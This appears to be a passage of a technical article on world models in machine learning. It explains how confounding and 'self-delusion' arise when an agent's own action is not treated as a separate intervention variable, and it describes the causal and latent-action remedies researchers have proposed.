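# World models in which the agent's own action is not a separate variable

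## World models and the place of the agent's action in them

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states of an environment, often so that an agent can compare possible actions before acting. The environment may be a kitchen seen through a robot's camera, a road, a video game or a web page. Engineers used models of system dynamics long before the name "world model" became popular, both in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward.

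The term "world model" now covers video generators, robot simulators and even language models, and writers disagree about how broadly it should apply. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) more strictly requires a model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, so producing plausible video is not enough.

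These definitions differ in how they treat the agent's action. A weather model does not need to represent what the forecaster does next, but a model that an agent plans with does need to represent the agent's next action. Many systems now called world models either do not represent the action or represent it in a way that does not work for planning.

### How a planner uses a world model

An agent plans with a world model in a loop. It proposes candidate sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, scores the predicted outcomes against a goal, and picks the best sequence. Usually it carries out only the first step or so, then observes the world again and starts over, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating. Engineers call this model predictive control.

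A recent robot system shows the loop at work. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a family of world models at Meta on 23 public data sets of robot manipulation, the largest model having 8 billion parameters. To set a task, a person supplies one photograph of the finished state, for instance a gripper in position around an object. A fixed image encoder turns the photograph into a grid of numerical features, z_g, and does the same for the current camera view. The planner then looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

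‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z_g‖₁

where ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) stands for the features that the model predicts after those H actions, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. It searches by the cross-entropy method: draw many action sequences at random, run the model forward on each, keep the ones that end nearest the goal, draw a new batch around those, and repeat. On a real robot arm, with no training specific to the task, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. In these trials the planner drew its candidate actions from a uniform distribution, so the proposals owed nothing to the habits of the people who had operated the robots in the training data.

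For the loop to work, the model has to accept any allowed action in any situation, including actions no sensible operator would have taken there, and predict the result. The comparison between actions also has to hold everything else fixed. Suppose a driving model infers from a sharp left swerve that there is an obstacle on the right, because human drivers swerve to avoid obstacles. A planner that compares swerving with driving straight on would then be comparing a road that has an obstacle with one that doesn't. Planning therefore needs an action variable, which is a distinct quantity in the model that represents what the agent does and that the planner can set to any allowed value without changing the rest of the scene.

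Standard control and reinforcement learning place the agent outside the probabilistic model. Textbooks write the model as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that the action here is an index that selects one distribution from a family, although the notation makes it look like another uncertain quantity. The model assigns no probability to the action, so choosing one cannot count as evidence about anything that happened earlier.

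The *policy*, which maps what the agent has seen to what it does, is separate from the world model. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction for robotics, stating that a world model is not by itself a policy or a controller and needs a planning or decision mechanism to complete it.

### Three ways to lose the action variable

The plainest way is for the data to contain no actions. Imagine a large collection of dashboard-camera clips from the internet in which cars come to a fork, and 70 in every 100 go left. A model that learns from the clips will predict a left turn with probability 0.7. It has no input through which anyone could ask what the driver would see after turning right. In symbols, the model learns

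p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the *behaviour policy*, meaning the rule, person or agent that chose the actions behind the recordings. The sum over actions blends the physics of the road with the habits of the drivers, and Zhu gives this averaging as the reason why such models are of limited use for planning and control.

The gap matters because the vast majority of online video has no action labels. For this reason, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call access to actions a critical bottleneck in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*. They add that it is unclear what counts as an action in such footage. The person holding the camera moves, but so do people who walk into the room, cars that enter the frame, and leaves on a tree, which are not agents.

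One remedy is to add an action input afterwards. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained first on video alone, whose predictions did not directly account for what an agent might do. The developers then trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, computing each "action" as the change in the arm's position, orientation and grip between neighbouring frames. The action input therefore received measured movements during training and commands during planning. The difference is slight for an arm that goes where its controller sends it, but it shows that engineers construct the action variable.

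The action can also stop being a separate variable when the model predicts it like the rest of the data. For example, a language model trained on a log of conversations between customers and a shop's help desk learns to continue the text, and it predicts the clerk's "I have issued a refund" in the same way as the customer's "thank you". If the model then plays the clerk, its own action is a string of symbols to which it assigns a probability, as it does to the customer's reply.

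*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, describes text generation in terms of states, actions and transitions. The state is the text so far, the only action is to append a token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition is trivial because the new state is the old text with the token added. Everything the model has learned is therefore in its rule for choosing the next token, and the model is both simulator and agent.

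Robotics has an equivalent in the *world action model*, which combines prediction of future video with generation of the robot's movements. Some of these models learn a single joint distribution over the next observation o′ and the action a, given the history h. Zhu shows that such a distribution splits in two ways (leaving out the task description, which conditions every term):

p(o′, a | h) = π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′)

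The same joint distribution over actions and observations can be factored in two orders. The model can pick an action and then predict its consequence, or it can predict a future and then use an *inverse dynamics model* to infer the action that would go with it. A language model trained on interaction logs learns the first factorization if the action comes before the observation in the text, and the second if it comes after.

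A planner can set a by hand and get p(o′ | h, a) from the model. But the model learned this probability from cases in which somebody had a reason for choosing a, and the probability still reflects those reasons even when the planner sets a.

Finally, a model may receive the action as an input but not use it. Suppose the driver brakes in every recording of a red light. A model trained on these recordings receives the pedal positions, but it can predict that the car will stop from the red light alone. If the pedal input is then changed to show the driver accelerating at a red light, the model may well still predict a stop.

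*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Push-T, a standard test in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In those situations, changing the action had less effect on the model's predictions, and the model did badly on Avoid-T, a variant in which the agent has to steer around the block using the same simple movements. Formally, the learned p(s′ | s, a) had moved closer to the averaged p(s′ | s) of a model trained without actions.

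Ordinary training does little to prevent a world model from ignoring the agent's action. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state, the action adds no information to the state, so a predictor that ignores it fits the recordings as well as one that uses it. The two predictors differ only outside the data's *support*, the combinations of state and action that the training data covers, and a planner that tries unusual actions constantly goes outside it.

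### Seeing, doing and imagining

A world model can mislead a planner even when its predictions respond to the action input and it has ample data. Explaining why requires some terms from the study of causation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a minimal case of the problem, and a medical story makes it concrete.

Half of a doctor's patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. The doctor reads each patient's chart and gives a drug to every mild case and no severe ones. The model's records list only whether each patient received the drug and whether they recovered. Every treated patient recovered and no untreated patient did. Two possible worlds fit these records. In one, the drug cures everyone who takes it and nobody recovers without it. In the other, the drug has no effect and mild cases recover on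 their own.

The doctor's rule is the behaviour policy. The severity of the illness is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both the recorded action and the outcome. *Conditioning* on the drug means updating on it as evidence, including evidence about the chart. Among patients who received the drug, the recovery rate is 100% in both worlds. An *intervention*, written do(drug), means setting the action from outside, so that it is no longer evidence about its usual causes. A patient picked at random and given the drug has a 100% chance of recovery in the first world but a 50% chance in the second. The doctor could not tell the two worlds apart from any number of further records of the same kind.

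The same problem can affect any model trained on other people's decisions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case, in which the past decision-maker may have seen something missing from the data. Selecting the cases with a particular action then also shifts the distribution of that unseen factor. For example, a person steering a robot by remote control may notice things its camera misses. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve do(a) for a commanded action and warn that conditioning on recorded actions does not by itself isolate their effects.

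Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds:

- Seeing, P(y | x), concerns what an observation indicates, as when a symptom points to a disease.
- Doing, P(y | do(x)), concerns what follows if I act: will my headache go away if I take aspirin?
- Imagining, P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns what would have happened in a case already observed, had the action been different: my headache went away after I took aspirin, but would it have gone anyway?

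Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, in order: what we can infer from what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened had we acted differently. Being able to answer questions of a later kind lets us answer those of an earlier kind, but not the reverse. Pearl argues that passive observation alone is never enough to predict the effects of an action, however large the dataset. A planner needs to predict those effects, but a model trained to predict recordings learns to answer questions of the first kind.

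Observation can be enough when combined with the right assumptions. Suppose the records do list severity, severity is the only confounder, and the doctor is less consistent, treating nine in ten mild cases and one in ten severe ones. In the world where the drug is inert, 90% of treated patients recover, so the drug looks like a cure. Pearl's adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), takes the recovery rate of treated patients at each level of severity z and weights it by how common that level is. The result is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, the correct recovery rate.

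The formula works only because the doctor occasionally departed from the rule. If no severe case had ever received the drug, the records would lack a recovery rate that the formula requires. Conditioning and intervention therefore agree when the model's inputs include everything relevant that the decision-maker responded to and the data cover the actions in question. They also agree when the actions were chosen purely at random, which is why medicine relies on randomised trials.

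The doctor's case proves that the error is possible, but not how often it does damage. Zholus and colleagues trained on recorded robot operation without correcting for confounding, and their planner still grasped objects two-thirds of the time. On a tabletop, the cameras probably capture most of what the operator was reacting to. A help-desk log is a harder case because the clerk may have looked up an account that doesn't appear in the text.

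### The agent inside its world

The problems so far have come from data and training. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that treating the agent's action as a separate variable was an idealisation to begin with, so even a well-designed experiment may not always make it separate. One of the two characters they compare, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can choose well by comparing the function's outputs for different presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

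Emmy is part of the environment she wants to improve, so which action she takes is a fact about that environment. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse. The usual way to choose is to pick the action with the highest reward, but this requires a function from actions to rewards, which Emmy does not have. If she knows herself well enough to be certain what she will do, she assigns every alternative probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Alexei avoids this problem because his model assigns no probabilities to his own button presses.

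Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*, and observe that the leading theories of rational agency assume such agents. Real machines fall between the two characters. Zhang and colleagues already include the robot in what they call the world, and a robot's arm often appears in its own camera image; only the command is left out. Leaving it out is a good approximation when a robot is picking up a cup, since the cup's movement does not depend on how the planner reached its decision. The approximation is worse when copies of the agent are acting elsewhere, when others can predict what the agent will do, or when much of what a model reads is its own earlier output, as in any long conversation with a language model.

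Researchers have responded with three views. The first is that an agent must treat its own actions as interventions, or it will mistake them for evidence about the world, an error called self-delusion. The second is that a model can recover missing actions from observation alone, by inferring latent actions from the changes between video frames. The third is that an agent should use a self-model to predict its own actions as part of the world. The disputes among these views concern five questions: whether sampling the actions of a successful agent gives good decisions, whether a model uses the action it receives, whether a world model can predict what would have happened, whether a language model distinguishes its own outputs from the world's responses to them, and whether models can predict their own behaviour.

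## The view that an agent's own actions must be treated as interventions

Drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice, including ice that a camera cannot detect. Suppose a self-driving car learns to imitate them from recordings that leave out the forecast. In the recordings, a fast car is good evidence of a dry road. When the car drives itself, its speed is no longer evidence about ice, because the car has not heard the forecast. But if its model treats its own speed like the drivers' speed, going fast will raise the predicted probability of a dry road, and the car will keep going fast.

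*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to illustrate self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues trace the error to a single term in Bayes' rule and propose deleting it. A model should condition on observations as usual but treat any action it has generated as an intervention, do(a). An agent can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

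### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and θ is the number of the box that contains it. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box. A model learns from many records of the expert's actions, each of which lists the box opened, a, and its contents, o, but not θ.

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty and is always right, because the expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there.

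Now the model takes the expert's place and samples an action from its own prediction. Say it draws box 1. Conditioning on that draw gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

so the model predicts the prize with probability 1 before the box is open. If it had drawn box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. In reality a random pick finds the prize half the time. Treating the pick as an intervention leaves θ at its original odds and gives the correct answer:

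P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The two ways of updating on an action and its result look like this side by side:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would have chosen a. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted. When the model acted without knowing θ, its choice had no connection to θ, so treating the action as an intervention removes the factor. Both calculations include P(o | θ, a), the evidence from the box's contents.

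In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) derive the second formula by considering who produced the history. If the learner did, the correct factor to multiply in is the learner's own rule for choosing actions. That rule depends only on what the learner has seen, so the factor is the same for every θ and cancels. An agent with an accurate model of its own rule could therefore get the same result by ordinary conditioning. People who argue that agents should predict their own actions start from this equivalence.

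The calculation also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a host fills the boxes after the player has pointed and always puts the prize in the chosen box. The records, and any probabilities learned from them, would be the same as before, but choosing box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so the player would be right to be certain of finding it.

### Twenty rounds at the slot machines

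With more rounds, the rule is to draw each action from

P(A_{t+1} | do(a₁, …, a_t), o₁, …, o_t)

The agent can compute this by multiplying the prior over θ by the likelihood of every observation so far, leaving out the likelihood of its own actions. It then averages the expert's policy over θ, weighted by the resulting probabilities. Equivalently, it can sample one value of θ from those probabilities and do what the expert would do if that value were the true one. Researchers already knew this method as Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using good ones.

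Ortega and colleagues use a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines (the arms) with unknown payout rates, to compare this rule with plain conditioning. The best of the five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The loss should count against arm 3, and under the interventional rule the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 1/5 to 1/13. Under conditioning, it rises to 1/3. The expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given inferior one, so the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six, while the loss divides them by only three. The odds therefore double, and the chance of pulling arm 3 again rises from 20% to about 27%. Under the interventional rule, that chance falls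 to about 14%.

Ortega and colleagues print three sampled runs of twenty rounds for each method. Arm 1 is the best arm. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, winning five times. In another it spent 14 rounds on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. In all three interventional runs, the agent tried several arms and was pulling arm 1 almost every time by the end. These six short runs illustrate the error but are far too few to estimate how often it occurs.

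Vuorio and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces the deluded policy. They trained recurrent neural networks, which have a memory of past steps, to imitate the expert on this same bandit. They used ten random seeds and episodes of 100 pulls, with fresh expert data for every update so that the networks could not fail for lack of data. The networks' probability of choosing the best arm closely matched the exact conditioning formula, both when they were following the expert's pulls and when they were choosing for themselves. In the second case they did much worse than the expert, so networks that learned the training task well also learned the deluded policy.

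Swamy and colleagues tested when the error matters by varying how often the expert makes mistakes and how often the feedback is misleading, with 100 trials of 2,000 pulls at each setting. With the exact interventional formula, the learner matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. With the conditioning formula, it matched the expert at some settings, but at others it picked an arm at random and repeated it for the rest of the run, so it was right one time in five. A small change in either rate could move it from success to complete failure.

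Conditioning succeeded over a wider range when the expert made more mistakes, because a careless expert's choices carry less information about θ. At the opposite extreme, Vuorio and colleagues describe the delusion as large when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy, since the model then gets most of its evidence from actions.

Engineers had seen the symptom before anyone explained it this way. Swamy and colleagues cite reports going back to 2006 of driving systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command, which they call *latching*. In their tests on simulated robots, giving an ordinary imitator a memory of the last five steps made it perform worse on average. The memory could have helped the imitator work out the hidden target speed, but it also let the imitator copy its own previous actions.

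*Causal confusion* is a related error that can produce the same behavior as self-delusion. For example, if a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, an imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake in response to the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most work on this problem assumes the true cause is in the imitator's observations, so the task is to find it. In self-delusion, the imitator does not observe the true cause.

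### Factual and counterfactual teaching

The formulas above need P(a | θ) and P(o | θ, a). A network trained on recordings has neither, since it only learns to predict the next symbol from the previous ones. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training procedure that leads a network to the interventional predictions without ever representing θ. It needs a live environment and an expert who is available throughout. Each episode runs as follows:

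1. Draw a task θ at random and show it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner outputs a probability for each action the expert might take next, then samples an action of its own from those probabilities.
3. The expert looks at the history so far and names the action it would take now. The training loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to that action. The expert's action then plays no further part.
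4. The learner predicts what it will observe. The environment responds to the learner's action, and the loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to the actual observation.
5. The learner's action and the observation go into its memory, and the next round begins at step 2.

Step 4 is *factual teaching* because the learner's target is what actually happened, while step 3 is *counterfactual teaching* because the target is what the expert would have done in the learner's position. In step 3, the learner is penalized only for giving a low probability to the action the expert preferred, not for the action it took.

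The procedure works because the learner chose the past actions in these episodes without knowing θ, so they carry no information about θ beyond what the observations already gave. In an expert's recordings, by contrast, past actions correlate with θ because the expert knew it. In the bandit, after the learner has pulled arm 3 and won nothing, the expert's next choice is arm 3 in about 14% of episodes. A network that minimises the loss will learn this probability, which is the interventional one.

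Counterfactual teaching resembles older methods. In DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2011, an expert labels the situations that a learner gets itself into. Swamy and colleagues state that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to another early algorithm, FORWARD, under this loss. Ortega and colleagues agree about the resemblance but give a different reason for asking the expert. DAgger's inventors wanted to stop a learner's small errors from carrying it into unfamiliar situations, a problem that shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues want to correct the bias that arises when the expert knows something the learner doesn't, which remains regardless of the amount of data or the power of the network.

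Recorded demonstrations alone cannot provide the signal in step 3. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 2. The learner's prediction is scored against that action, and then the learner samples arm 4. The recording does not show what reward arm 4 would have given or what the expert would have done after seeing it. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 4 doesn't help, because an expert who starts with arm 4 is probably in a world where arm 4 is best. Even a data set containing every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning only from recordings and say that any solution must make assumptions about the hidden factor.

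Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can suffice in principle, under one set of strong assumptions. They assume that the hidden factor stays fixed throughout each demonstration, and that there are infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, in which the expert tries every action in every state again and again. A learner can then work out from any single demonstration how its world responds and how its expert behaves. It can compare those responses with the ones it is getting, ignoring which actions the expert took, and follow the experts whose worlds match. No real data set comes close to meeting these conditions.

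The practical method replaces the missing data with exploration. The learner acts in the environment and trains a network to infer the hidden factor from how the environment responds. It then applies this network to the stored demonstrations and learns to imitate the expert given the inferred factor. The learner needs access to the environment, but the expert doesn't have to be present.

They tried the method on three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander that might have two of its controls swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. Ordinary imitation did much worse than an imitator that knew the hidden factor. DAgger did nearly as well as that informed imitator in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third, where the four-legged robot often set off in the wrong direction.

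A model can still learn most of what it needs from recordings. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues for training on them first and then retraining on data that includes the model's own actions. The first stage teaches the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, which takes a great deal of data, and the second removes the delusion with relatively little further training. Chat models go through a similar sequence, though how well it works for them is an empirical question.

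### A bear in the forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can make this error without imitation. It can draw wrong conclusions from its own past experience, even when it is learning a world model for planning.

In their example, FuzzyBear, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" is therefore worth

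½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25

The agent has been to the forest many times and has behaved sensibly, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies. It now trains a model to predict reward from the list of actions alone. In its experience "forest, hug" was nearly always followed by a reward of 1, so the model learns a value close to 1. In symbols, it learns

p(r | forest, hug) = Σ_s p(s | forest, hug) p(r | s, hug)

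where s is the kind of bear. The value of the plan depends on p(s | forest), which is half and half. The model has used p(s | forest, hug) instead, which is almost all teddy, because the agent's earlier self looked at the bear before deciding.

The mistake matters when the agent has an alternative to the forest. In a second version, the agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. This is the best choice, since even an agent that looks at the bear before acting gets only 0.5 on average from the forest. A planner using the learned model predicts a reward of nearly 1 from the forest, so it goes there. Rezende and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a model could learn from hospital records that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

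A model that predicts every intermediate observation avoids this problem. It would first generate a bear, with each kind equally likely, and then predict the result of hugging that bear. But generating a full camera image at every imagined step is slow and difficult, so engineers often use *partial models*, which leave out some or all of the intermediate observations. One of them is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. It predicts rewards and values from a starting point and a sequence of actions.

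Leaving out the intermediate observations is harmless in chess, because the starting position and the moves determine every position in between. When chance also affects the outcome, the omitted observations become confounders, because the policy's actions and the reward both depended on them and the model has no access to them.

### Repairing the model from inside the policy

The repair uses Pearl's adjustment formula, or *back-door adjustment*. The formula needs an observed variable z that blocks every route by which the confounder influences the action, as severity did in the doctor's records. Finding such a variable usually requires knowledge that nobody has about what causes people's decisions. An artificial agent is an exception, because its designers built the process that turns its observations into actions. Rezende and colleagues point out that z can be any quantity that carries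 all of the internal state's influence on the action. The whole internal state would work but is hard to predict. The policy's list of action probabilities is more compact. The simplest choice is the *intended action*, in agents that explore by occasionally replacing the action they have chosen with a random one.

With the intended action as z, the model learns how often each intention occurs and what follows from each pairing of intention and executed action. An agent that has learned to behave sensibly in the forest gives these results:

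| Intended action | Executed action | Bear | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | Teddy | 1 |
| Hug | Run | Teddy | 0 |
| Run | Hug | Grizzly | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | Grizzly | 0 |

Each intention occurs half the time. Hugging regardless of the intention gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25, the true value of the plan. Hugging only when the intention is to hug gives 0.5, the highest value available in the forest. Both are below 0.6, so the planner stays at home. The model never has to generate a picture of a bear, because the intention already contains the relevant information about the bear.

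The table's third row, which covers hugging grizzlies, exists only because exploration sometimes makes the agent hug when it meant to run. The adjustment requires these accidents for the same reason that it required the doctor to depart from the rule sometimes.

### Results with the repaired models

Rezende and colleagues first calculated what perfectly trained models would predict, so that imperfect learning could not affect the comparison. They generated 500 random policies for the forest and worked out what each kind of model would learn from each policy's experience. The uncorrected model's predictions became less realistic as the policy improved, and for the best policy it predicted a reward of 1, although the most an agent can get is 0.5. The corrected model never predicted more than the agent could achieve or less than the old policy already received. It was useful even with a terrible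 policy, because if the agent tended to hug grizzlies and run from teddies, the planner could do the opposite of what the agent intended.

They then trained neural networks. In a version of the task where the agent could stay at home, they compared several kinds of model using a three-step search, and only the uncorrected model failed to solve the task. In another experiment, repeated 50 times, they trained a policy entirely inside each model, using experience in which the agent made the right choice in the forest 90% of the time. In that experience 90% of the hugged bears are teddies, so "forest, hug" appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The policy trained in the uncorrected model had a predicted return above 0.6 but earned less than 0.6. The policy trained in the corrected model earned the full 0.6, and its predicted return was accurate.

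The effect also appeared in more complex settings. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly lower scores. In a three-dimensional maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right, and the agent had learned to go where the food was. In simulated continuations, the corrected model produced food about half the time, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model produced it too often.

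MuZero performed better than the theory suggested. Rezende and colleagues found several features of its search that limit the harm from the model's errors. MuZero correctly estimates the value of "visit the forest", before any choice about hugging, because the model conditions on the situation in which the agent made that first decision. This estimate makes the search less likely to follow the forest branch. The search also favours actions that the existing policy rates as likely, so it tends to avoid the error if the policy already stays at home most of the time. The harm therefore depends on how much a planner relies on the later, contaminated predictions.

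*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that in random environments, MuZero's training loss may also fail to recover correct values even when its model of the environment is perfect. Hidden information does not explain this failure, so a poor result from MuZero in a random environment is weak evidence of confounding.

The repair has limits. A corrected model can evaluate only policies that respond to the starting state, the past actions and z. To evaluate a policy that reacts to some detail of the bear that never affected the agent's intention, the agent has to collect new data. The agent also has to keep exploring. Late in the maze training, when the policy had become almost deterministic, the corrected model too began to predict too much food.

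The most serious limit is that somebody has to record z when the agent acts. This is easy when the data comes from the agent's own experience, but a dashboard video doesn't include what the driver intended, so the repair does little for models trained on recordings of people.

### The same bias in newer methods

Recent robot-learning methods often choose a short sequence of actions, a *chunk*, instead of one action at a time. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, to score whole chunks from their starting state. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that these scores can have the FuzzyBear problem. The recorded actions may have responded to events in the middle of the chunk, but a robot that carries out the same chunk without using new observations cannot respond to such events. The critic cannot distinguish a sequence that works reliably from one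 that worked because the circumstances happened to suit it.

Li and colleagues measure the problem by *open-loop consistency*. Take a recorded sequence of actions, replay it blindly from the same starting state, and compare the states that result with those in the recordings. If the two distributions differ by at most ε for every sequence in the data, the loss from acting on the learned chunks is at most

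3ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ))

where h is the length of the chunk and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward at each later step. If the distributions match only on average over sequences, no useful guarantee holds, because the learner may pick exactly the sequence that succeeded by luck. FuzzyBear fails the stricter test badly. Half of all visits to the forest meet a grizzly, but hardly any of the recorded visits that ended in a hug did, so ε is close to ½.

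The method keeps the long chunks of actions for scoring but trains the robot's policy to output only the first few actions before looking again. On a simulated task with four cubes, it succeeded 92% of the time, against 35% for the best version that committed to whole chunks. Shorter outputs are also easier to learn, so the improvement does not show how much the bias hurt performance.

Other recent work deals with recordings that lack z. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, consider data in which a hidden context influenced both the actions and their results. They call ordinary model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in this setting because it does not estimate the quantities a planner needs. Their correction relies on proxies, observed variables that carry enough information about the hidden context to work out the expected rewards.

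A common alternative is to reweight the recordings by how likely the old policy was to take each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this also fails because the correct weights depend on the probability of the action given everything the decision-maker saw, but the analyst can estimate only its probability given what the data set contains.

Treating the agent's own actions as interventions may not be enough if an observation is misleading. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an expert steering in gusty wind, which also disturbs a nearby compass. The compass reading has no effect on what happens next. An imitator that sees the compass but cannot feel the wind learns to turn right whenever the needle points east, because the same gust moved the needle and prompted the expert to turn. An imitator's designers therefore also have to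 choose which observations it should use.

### When conditioning is good enough

Ortega and colleagues accept that the distinction often makes no practical difference. If the boxes had glass lids, θ would be visible before the model's choice, and conditioning on that choice would add no information. They think observations nearly reveal the task in many real domains, but they do not measure how many.

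The size of the risk depends on how much the expert's choices reveal about the hidden factor. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* measures this by the divergence

D_KL( p(a | s) ‖ p(a) )

between the choices of someone who sees the hidden state s and the choices predicted without it. It is one bit in the box game, where the expert's pick gives the answer away, and about 0.55 bits on the first pull of the five-armed bandit. It is zero when the expert ignores the hidden state. What happens next depends on how quickly observations can correct the first wrong inference. In the bandit a losing pull is weaker evidence than the choice that preceded it, so the error can persist for as long as the agent plays.

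The argument also applies to agents that choose actions by conditioning on a desired result, such as a high score. Ortega and colleagues note that picking the result is itself an action, so conditioning on it can produce false information about the task.

Applying the rule requires deciding which event inside the agent counts as the action. In the box game, the model's pick was random and revealed nothing. In the forest, the agent's intention to hug was excellent evidence of a teddy, but the executed hug was no evidence once a planner set it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this difference in policies that take the agent's intended action as an input before choosing what to do. In one of its examples, the visible state and the intended action together are enough to infer the hidden confounder. An agent whose intentions respond to something its model leaves out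 should therefore treat the intention as evidence and only the executed action as an intervention.

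## The view that actions can be recovered from observation alone

An agent can treat an action as an intervention only if it knows what the action was. A video of somebody playing a platform game does not include the button presses, but a viewer can usually work them out. Thousands of pixels change between frames, mostly because the character ran left, ran right or jumped. Anyone who knows which of these happened can draw the next frame from the current one. If the action is the simplest explanation of how one frame becomes the next, a model that has to encode those changes in a short form should learn the actions without labels.

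Most video world models that take actions as input were trained on games whose software logs every key press. *Olaf-World* (2026) points out that this limits each model to one set of controls. A model that inferred the actions from the footage could learn from any video.

### How a latent action model works

A *latent action* is a code that a model infers from the change between frames and uses in place of a recorded action. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, describe the design of LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023 and on which many later systems build. It works as follows:

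1. An inverse dynamics model receives two consecutive frames, o and o′, and outputs a code z.
2. A bottleneck limits how much z can hold, for example by forcing it to be one of a fixed set of codes. Otherwise z could simply be a copy of o′.
3. A forward model receives o and z, but not o′, and outputs a predicted next frame, ô′.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the error ‖ô′ − o′‖².
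5. The trained inverse model then assigns a code to every pair of frames in the video collection, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame.
6. A small set of recordings with known actions trains a decoder that translates codes into real commands.

The last two steps produce a policy. Genie, a 2024 system, instead used the codes as input to a world model. It learned interactive environments from unlabelled video, and a person could play in them by choosing codes. The code z replaces the action a in p(s′ | s, a), giving the kind of model a planner needs.

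### How few action labels are enough

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured how many action labels a world model needs to learn its controls. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Where a recording has no actions, Dreamer 4 receives a learned placeholder instead of an inferred code, so it is not a latent action model.

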